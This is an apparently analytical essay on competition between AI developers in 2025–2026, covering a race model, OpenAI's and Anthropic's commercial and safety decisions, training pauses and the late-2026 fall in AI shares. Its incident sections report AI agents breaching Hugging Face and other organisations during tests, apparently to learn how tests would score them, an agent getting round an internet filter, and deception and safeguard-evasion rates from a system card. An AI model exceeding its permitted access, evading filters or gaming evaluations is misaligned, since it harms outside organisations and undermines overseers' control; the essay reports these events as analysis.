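Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit how much research a laboratory does or change the reward for arriving first.

The audits could still make development safer if they led laboratories to do more safety work. Gan calculates that if every laboratory raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further, but the extra safety work makes speed less dangerous, so the laboratories would also speed up, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety work and a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4%.

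The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the assumptions. Laboratories in the model respond only to the prize, the hazard and the value of getting money sooner, so an agreement that changes none of these can't change their behavior. In practice, audits take time, and a company that had to satisfy an auditor before each release might move more slowly, but the model does not include releases. Gan also says that the model does not measure how well the audits would work.

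A promise by one laboratory would reduce the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as the common rule would. If one of the three cut its research to 0.06%, the others would slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. The laboratories would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every finding immediately, because none could get ahead. Gan warns that foreign rivals could read the findings too.

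### From players and equations to companies

The experiment took about 20 minutes, and a player could win at most a few pounds. An AI company's directors have far more to lose, and they decide together, over months, with advice from people who disagree. Large stakes might make them more careful than the players, or more afraid of losing. We can't tell which from the experiment, because every player competed for the same prize.

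The players' response to a rival's risk-taking is the finding most likely to apply to real companies. People also copy a partner's last move in many other experiments, including games unrelated to technology. But the players saw every move their rival made, while a company sees when its rival releases a model and may not learn how long the rival tested it. Its directors may therefore react to a rumour that the rival has cut its testing, or take a fast release as proof that it has. A forecaster should consider what the directors believe about their rival's safety work as well as what the rival is doing.

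Nobody in the experiment or in Gan's model could run out of money. A new experiment could charge players for each round and let some go bankrupt. Until someone runs one, the best guide to how a laggard will respond to losing money is a comparison of two theories. Fudenberg and Koh's laggard keeps racing because development costs it nothing, while Harris and Vickers's may give up because research is expensive. A company a year behind its rival has good reason to keep trying if it has cash for three more years, but if it has cash for only six months, it can stay in the race only if new investors fund it.

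## OpenAI and Anthropic from December 2025 to September 2026

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was in roughly that position. It lost about $8 billion that year on revenue of about $13 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*, and it could keep building larger models only because investors kept funding it. Google and Anthropic were gaining on it. Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021.

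Anthropic also lost money, but its sales were growing much faster than OpenAI's. Both companies are based in San Francisco and compete for many of the same customers, so a change in the economy or the law should have affected both. If falling behind makes a developer take more risk, OpenAI should have become more aggressive than Anthropic. Two companies are too few to prove a rule, but both publish a good deal about what they do, and reporters follow them closely.

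### The code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best model on a number of measures. About two weeks later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business (Goldman, 2025).

ChatGPT still had a larger audience than Gemini. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, report that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users and Gemini had 650 million monthly users, a count that includes people who rarely open the app. But visits to ChatGPT's website fell to 5.84 billion in November, while visits to Gemini's rose by 14.3% to 1.35 billion. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share of the business market at 27% and Anthropic's at 40%. OpenAI disputes those figures and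 notes that Menlo has invested in Anthropic. The pressure on OpenAI came mainly from rivalry and to a small extent from stagnation, and Kahn and colleagues did not think the company was in danger of collapse.

OpenAI would concentrate on ChatGPT and the models behind it for eight weeks. Altman postponed advertising, a larger shopping service and, to a lesser extent, agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). He also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). OpenAI had counted on advertising and shopping to help it break even by 2030, so Altman was giving up income to defend the company's lead.

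OpenAI's response looks more like threat rigidity than a gamble, because Altman himself ordered the company to focus on its main product. But OpenAI's familiar routine was to release models quickly, so falling back on it did not mean slowing down.

A forecaster had some warning, since Altman had said of his rivals, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." OpenAI had also declared code reds before, over the Chinese developer DeepSeek and over Claude, but its chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed them in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) only after the new one had become public. Outsiders also don't know how many rival models OpenAI ignored, so they can't work out a base rate.

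### How quickly GPT-5.2 followed

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, nine days after the press reported the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had been working on the model for many months, although the timing suggests a rushed response. She said the code red had helped with the release but had not set its date. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that some customers had been trying the model for several weeks, which implies that OpenAI had a working version before the memo.

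The Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI employees wanted more time before the release of GPT-5.2 and that executives overruled them. The review *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* notes that this could mean executives pushed the release recklessly, or only that three people out of 25 objected. It finds no sign of recklessness in this release, but doubts that a company releasing a model every month could give each one enough attention.

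OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports safety tests in which the version that reasons before answering misled users less often in ordinary conversations but more often in some artificial tests.

| Share of deceptive answers | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had caused deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
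| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |

OpenAI blames the missing-image result partly on instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left the model no way to report that it had no image. The faster version of GPT-5.2 also did worse than its predecessor against known tricks for getting round its safeguards, giving acceptable answers 88% of the time, compared with 98% for its predecessor. OpenAI attributed some of these failures to faulty grading and said it would investigate the rest for future updates. OpenAI therefore did test the model, but released it with weaknesses it knew about. The card has no section on how long testing took, so it is unclear whether OpenAI spent fewer weeks on it than usual.

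OpenAI postponed the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT from December to early 2026 while it worked on telling teenagers from adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Simo said the same day that she had nothing to announce on advertising. OpenAI had put off advertising to compete with Google, but within two months it returned to the idea to earn money, announcing in January that it would test advertisements on free and cheaper accounts in the United States.

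### Missed targets and the end of Sora

OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and then its revenue target for the first quarter of 2026. It had already committed to spend about $600 billion on data centres, 20 times the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, worried that revenue might not grow fast enough to pay for the computing contracts. The board also questioned Altman's strategy of securing ever more computing power. Altman and Friar denied that they disagreed. Some shareholders doubted whether Altman should lead the company through its planned initial public offering, according to another report in The Decoder.

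OpenAI responded by raising $122 billion, the largest funding round in Silicon Valley's history, although some of the money came with conditions. In April it rewrote its partnership with Microsoft, its biggest investor. The new terms capped the revenue the companies share and ended Microsoft's exclusive right to use OpenAI's technology, according to *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (Chivers, 2026). OpenAI also dropped Sora and a Sora partnership with Disney that it had announced only in December.

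In an Associated Press interview that WTOP published in April, Friar called the closure "a little heartbreaking" but said OpenAI needed enough computing power for its next model. About 95% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users paid nothing and were expensive to serve. Businesses provided 40% of revenue, up from 20% in 2024, and OpenAI expected their share to reach half by the end of the year.

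OpenAI had become more cautious about its range of products but was still developing its models aggressively. It shut down peripheral products and used the computing power for its next release. The turn to business customers also fits Cyert and March's claim that managers look for a solution close to the problem. OpenAI was losing those customers to Anthropic, so it built products for them.

The change did not quickly improve OpenAI's finances. CTech reports that in the second quarter OpenAI's revenue rose by 17.5% to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss rose by 32.3% to $12.3 billion. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) puts annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) in August at about $40 billion for OpenAI and more than $65 billion for Anthropic.

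These figures may be too high. OpenAI's executives have suggested that Anthropic's figure is inflated because it includes money owed to Amazon and Google. OpenAI's figure is well above the $27 billion a year that its second-quarter sales imply, so either sales jumped over the summer or the figure overstates them. Still, OpenAI's position was probably worse in August than in December. Altman told TIME that the company had fallen behind where it wanted to be in research and had made mistakes with its products.

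### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic was gaining ground when it loosened its best-known safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models with specified dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If its safety procedures could not keep up, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

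Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made delay depend on competitors. An appendix to the policy applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The table's last row is an inference from what the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
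| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' protection, and delay until it does |
| Neither | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic would stop delaying if it believed it had lost its significant lead, because its policy promises a delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In a close race between secretive companies, Anthropic would often have neither a clear lead nor strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards. It would still have to publish regular risk reports and maintain its existing protections.

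The policy justifies the change by citing a collective action problem, in which one developer's restraint achieves little unless others join in. According to the policy, if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive was blunter, telling TIME, as Semafor reports, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen.

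In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. Tests of dangerous abilities had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models appeared before the results did. Anthropic also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that no company could build some safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable states, described in a RAND report as "currently not possible".

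In its headline, PC Gamer called the commitment Anthropic's "defining safety promise" and mocked the reason for dropping it. A more serious objection is that every developer can use the collective-action argument, and if all of them do, none will pause even when all would prefer to. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, when pausing would be expensive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* treats the danger of less responsible developers taking the lead as the company's main justification. That danger is real, but a company that wants to continue for commercial reasons would make the same argument.

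Anthropic has a partial answer, because its policy commits it to match careful rivals, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, companies can hold back if each expects the others to do so. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had also reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anyone who read that reservation in 2023 could have predicted that Anthropic might drop the pledge in a close race, but not when.

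OpenAI already had a similar clause. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's, because OpenAI can weaken its safeguards only after a rival has acted, while Anthropic can decline to pause just because it has no lead.

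OpenAI wrote its clause more than seven months before the code red, and Anthropic revised its policy while its sales were rising, so losses don't explain either text. Both companies were still doing well when they wrote down what they would do if a rival behaved badly. Forecasters can read such documents long before trouble starts, but the documents only show what a company will allow itself to do, which may differ from what it does.

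### The July incidents and the first pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In an investigation published in August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

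Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. The breaches went back to April, about three months before the disclosure.

Both companies slowed part of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

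Altman's public statements also changed. In late August, ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported on an interview in which he discussed the company's mistakes. He told Axios (2026) that OpenAI would from now on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

Axios published this on 3 September, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier, OpenAI had named Astra its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. It restricted the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI had become more cautious about who could use the model's dangerous abilities, but it still released the model. eWeek noted that OpenAI's spending on computing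 was still rising.

### The second pause and the shelved model

OpenAI stopped again within the month. By 25 September it had announced that it was pausing all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, as well as internal use of those models with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had enough additional safeguards.

News reports differ on the cause of the pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

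On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is stronger evidence of caution than the August pause, because OpenAI was losing money and still withheld a finished product it could have sold, less than four weeks after releasing the previous one.

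### Calls for slower progress

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, according to the news agency ANI.

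Evaluators can report a danger, but their presence doesn't require a company to train models more slowly. Amodei asked for coordination on the pace of progress but did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took the same position in February, and version 3.4, of 8 July, still had its appendix on competitors. Amodei's essay was therefore less of a reversal than it seemed, and the pauses are better evidence that Anthropic had changed its behavior.

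Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was defending each company's right to decide for itself, which still allows Meta to be cautious.

### Position, shock and regulation

The table compares the main events with three possible explanations. "Partly" means an explanation fits some of what happened but leaves out something important.

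| Event | Direction | Competitive position | Shock of the incidents | Expected regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December: OpenAI's code red | Aggressive on its main product | Yes | No | No |
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge | Aggressive on safety commitments | Partly: it feared rivals but was gaining | No | Yes: it expected little |
| By April: OpenAI closes Sora and turns to businesses | Cautious on products, aggressive on models | Yes | No | No |
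| July and August: both companies pause some work | Cautious on training and testing | No | Yes | Partly |
| September: OpenAI releases Astra | Aggressive on release, cautious on access | Yes | Partly: the restrictions | Partly: the restrictions |
| September: Amodei and Altman call for a slower pace | Cautious in public statements | Partly: it fits Amodei better | Yes | Yes |
| September: Zuckerberg disagrees | Against joint restraint | Partly | Partly | No |
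| September: OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 | Cautious on training and release | No | Yes | Partly |

Competitive position explains OpenAI's commercial decisions well but the pauses in training poorly. OpenAI had lost users and business customers, and it moved money, staff and computing power towards winning them back. By August it had fallen further behind Anthropic. If falling behind made it more willing to take risks, it should have been less willing to stop training than before, yet it paused. Anthropic also paused, although it was gaining.

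The leading company may gain from a general slowdown because it would keep its lead. Amodei's proposal fits that motive, and Zuckerberg's reluctance fits a company that still wants to catch up. Altman's agreement fits less well, because a slowdown could have left OpenAI behind Anthropic in sales. These motives are guesses, and all three men may have meant what they said.

The incidents explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their different positions, acted similarly at about the same time. They also explain why both companies paused the training and tests in which agents had been dangerous but kept selling their existing models. OpenAI paused again after its agents again went where they shouldn't have. If the companies had only wanted to reassure the public, they could have announced a broad review and continued the training.

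The companies may have been responding to new information rather than to shock. The break-ins showed that agents could do serious damage outside a test, which would have led even a calm director to raise the estimated chance of an accident and spend more on preventing one. The response was also cheap, at least in August. A two-week pause in training probably cost OpenAI much less than it would have cost Boeing to ground the 737 MAX, which Boeing kept in service after the first crash.

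The two pauses were not independent. Anthropic announced its pause 13 days after OpenAI did, and may have found it easier to stop because its rival had. In the experiment with two invented companies, people tended to respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, and careful moves may also encourage careful ones. But Anthropic had been investigating its own breaches since July, so it didn't need OpenAI's example.

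Anthropic's behaviour over the whole period fits surprisingly well with the idea that it was responding to the regulation it expected. In February it thought Washington unlikely to restrain its rivals, and it loosened its pledge. On 19 May Fortune ran the headline "Washington suddenly warms to regulating AI", and by September Amodei wanted cooperation between governments. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. A company that expects rules has good reason to help write them and to look responsible while doing so.

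The timing of the pauses counts against regulation as their main cause. The political change that Fortune described came in May, and Fortune covered a Trump administration crackdown on Anthropic in June, but the known pauses came only after the break-ins. In mid-September President Trump dismissed the idea of AI guardrails, yet OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 two weeks later. But the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the labs by then, and a company can fear an investigation even if it expects no new law. OpenAI's planned share sale would have given it a further reason to avoid another scandal.

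The incidents therefore best explain the pauses, and competitive position best explains the commercial changes. Regulation probably affected what the companies said more than when they paused. Much of this analysis relies on events from a single summer and on the companies' own accounts of their reasons. The agents' break-ins also make it much harder to tell how OpenAI's losses alone affected its safety work.

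### What a forecast from OpenAI's losses would have missed

ITPro's *2025 marked the beginning of the end for OpenAI* (2025) described a company that lacked direction, had lined up more than $1 trillion in spending, and had released GPT-5.2 at "breakneck speed". A forecaster reading this in January 2026 could reasonably have predicted that OpenAI would close side projects and look for paying customers, and it did both.

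OpenAI had no obvious way to pay for its spending on computing, but investors supplied the money. The same forecaster might have wrongly expected OpenAI to cut that spending. A company's losses limit its spending only if nobody will cover them, so the forecaster would have had to predict investors' willingness to fund OpenAI as well as its revenue.

A forecast that desperation would weaken OpenAI's safety work is harder to score. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 with known weaknesses and released Astra at the Critical level. But it also paused training twice, shelved a model, and scaled back the adult mode, which might have earned money but carried obvious risks. A forecast that OpenAI would cut corners would have been partly right about release speed in December, but wrong about training in August and about GPT-6.1 in September.

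The forecaster would also have watched the wrong company, because Anthropic, not OpenAI, made the clearest change to a written safety commitment in this period. Anthropic was winning customers when it made the change. Its policy documents and the growing competition among developers were better clues than any developer's losses.

The break-ins were the hardest part to foresee. In December OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching even the High level in cybersecurity, one below Critical. A forecaster who relied on that report to predict the next year would have had little reason to expect hundreds of OpenAI's agents to attack another company seven months later. It would have been easier to forecast that if its agents broke into a real company's systems, OpenAI would probably stop some training for a few weeks, regardless of its finances.

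## The fall in AI shares from October 2026

AI shares began to fall about a week after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. Within a few weeks, the fall had put financial pressure on almost the whole industry, whereas the July break-ins involved the agents of two companies. The fall is therefore a better test than the break-ins of how AI companies respond to bad financial news, although it is so recent that some responses may not have appeared yet.

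The Nasdaq composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record high on 6 October 2026. On 29 October Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 12%, its worst day on record, after its quarterly cash flow became more negative, according to *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026). In the week to 20 November the Nasdaq composite lost 10%, its worst week since March 2020. The broadcaster CNA (2026) reported that on 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the same exchange, was briefly 20% below its record close, and that an index of chip makers was more than 43% below its June peak.

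NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* lists several causes of the fall. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, then resigned over a personal scandal, although he returned within weeks. Investors also doubted that AI companies would ever earn enough to justify their spending. These events came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

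### Trouble in the debt market

The companies in the most immediate trouble were "neoclouds", which borrow to build data centres and rent out the computing power. By 25 November the yield on bonds due in 2031 from one neocloud, CoreWeave, had risen to almost 18%. The cost of insuring against default reached a record for CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and even Alphabet.

As a simplified example of what an 18% yield means, suppose a safe borrower pays 5% a year, and a lender who lends a risky company 100 would recover 40 if it defaulted. The lender expects to get back 105, the same as from the safe borrower, if the chance of default is about one in six (5/6 × 118 + 1/6 × 40 = 105). Lenders usually want extra payment for bearing the risk, so the true chance would be lower.

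Neoclouds are therefore closer than the large AI developers to the point where gambling for resurrection becomes worthwhile. But their lenders, unlike a bank's insured depositors, have reason to stop a reckless bet.

### Results for the third quarter

OpenAI told investors on 10 November that its revenue had risen by about half since the second quarter, to $10 billion. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. (CTech's figure of $12.3 billion for the second-quarter loss probably includes costs that the adjusted figure leaves out.) Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. After similar adjustments, it had a profit margin of 11%, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

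Anthropic's sales growth had slowed, however, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. It was stagnating by its own standards while OpenAI was making losses. Growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple sales in a year, but investors had hoped for more. In mid-August shareholders talked of a $2 trillion valuation, but by late October they expected about $1.5 trillion, the news site TechCentral.ie reports.

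Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November. The sale raised $91 billion, according to The Standard (2026). The shares gained 17% on the first day, fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, and were at $98.85 early on 30 November. Forecasters who used the share price to judge how optimistic the company's leaders were would have had to revise their forecasts twice in eleven days.

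### Anthropic's prospectus

Before selling shares, an American company must publish a prospectus that describes its business and the risks to buyers. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, and 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what its directors expect. But they show where the company thinks money and safety conflict.

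Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that do not adopt them. In a draft IPO filing that Reuters saw in September, it called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company also tied its revenue to a constant series of new models. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for six months, all the models it sells would be older than that.

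Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it owes this money however its business performs. That is nearly 13 years of sales at the rate of the first half of 2026, or about six years at the third-quarter rate. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), one set of agreements, with SpaceX, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent an average of about $1.5 billion a month on all its computing.

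Anthropic's customers pay mostly by usage, so its income can fall quickly while its costs stay fixed. Anthropic warned that slow growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophe.

These passages gave forecasters in October good reason to expect Anthropic to keep training and releasing models at full speed. After reading the filing closely, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down, at least a little.

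### What the companies did

The table lists the main actions that companies took or announced after the record of 6 October.

| Date | Company | Action | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Kept or raised very large spending plans | Aggressive on spending |
| By 31 October | OpenAI | Cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion | Smaller, but perhaps not by choice |
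| 9 November | Anthropic | Announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Usual pace on products |
| 22 November | OpenAI | Proposed common limits on the most advanced models | Cautious in public statements |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Disclosed a training delay, paused releases and staff moves | Cautious on training, releases and safety work |

The large technology companies kept up their spending. Microsoft said in late October that its capital spending would accelerate. On 30 October the credit rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook for Meta to negative. It forecast that Meta's capital spending would rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027 and $252 billion in 2028, and expected Meta to spend $132 billion more than it takes in over those three years. Meta disagreed with S&P and planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares. In early December Meta still planned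 to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*.

That is weaker evidence of boldness than it seems, because companies order chips and buildings long in advance and had settled most of their 2026 spending before the market fell. Meta, Alphabet and the others also announced their plans before the worst weeks of November. Their next quarterly results, early in 2027, will be the first good chance to see whether the fall changed those plans.

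OpenAI's smaller target came with a lower expected valuation, $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion. OpenAI may use up as much as $45 billion of cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian press report that cites The Information. At that rate, $20 billion would last a little over five months and $30 billion would last eight. But OpenAI had also raised $122 billion earlier in the year, and because it was worth more than a trillion dollars, its owners had a great deal to lose, unlike those of an insolvent savings bank.

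OpenAI also cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from Anthropic. The price war started before the fall in shares, so these cuts were not necessarily a response to it. OpenAI had cut the price of one leading model by 80% in July, and Anthropic had cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Customers could also turn to free-to-download models, which trailed the paid ones by only about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate that TechCentral.ie cites.

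### The six-week delay

Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The Los Angeles Times attributed this view to competition with China. Amodei's essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could build AI safely. He still wanted the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

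Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models and held back one model from full internal use. Smaller research projects continued.

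Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival that kept working, a six-week delay would roughly halve its lead.

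Under a second, much weaker measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and to give researchers time to examine each model first. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long.

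The mathematician Olle Häggström found this hopelessly inadequate. In September he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revised the 50 to 85. Häggström supposes that, once self-improvement begins, AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, compared with about 12 to 18 months under Amodei's recommendation. But this comparison applies to the 14-day wait, and Häggström's metaphor represents the delay in training less fairly.

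Both measures are promises that Anthropic can change, and it has a mixed record on its September promise to accept outside evaluators. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have since let evaluators in but withheld the employee-like access the companies had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

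Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to decide when developers should stop. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI publishes its logarithm. On OpenAI's own computer code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. The equivalent for the recent model was 2.1 options.

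Small improvements can matter a great deal. Pachocki wrote that the model at 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a certain limit until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He did not specify the limit, and no other developer had publicly agreed to the proposal when he made it.

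Perplexity has a weakness as a limit because it covers only the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were similar, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Developers also test their models on different data, so a rival could not easily check whether OpenAI had kept to the limit.

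OpenAI gave something up by publishing its scores, which show competitors where it stands. Publishing them might make an agreement easier, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain restraint only if they cannot hide their progress for long. But OpenAI did not commit to slowing down if the others refused. Anthropic's delay is therefore stronger evidence of caution than OpenAI's proposal, even though Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

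### Why Anthropic slowed down

Besides caution, the most obvious explanation for Anthropic's delay is that it wanted to save money. Világgazdaság suggests that slower development could help the company's profits. Only 27% of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers. Much of the rest went on training, research and free users.

But most of Anthropic's contracts are fixed, so it has to pay for chips whether or not it trains a model on them. At the full rate, six weeks of the SpaceX agreements alone would cost about $4.3 billion. Anthropic gains from the delay only if it can use the chips to serve customers it could not otherwise have served. Some of the staff it moved to safety work came from the team that runs its models for users, which is an odd choice for a company trying to earn more from its existing models.

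Anthropic also had plenty of cash, with about $131 billion on 30 June and another $91 billion from the later share sale. Shareholders could not have forced it to cut spending, because its founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as the shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement, but other news could have caused the rise.

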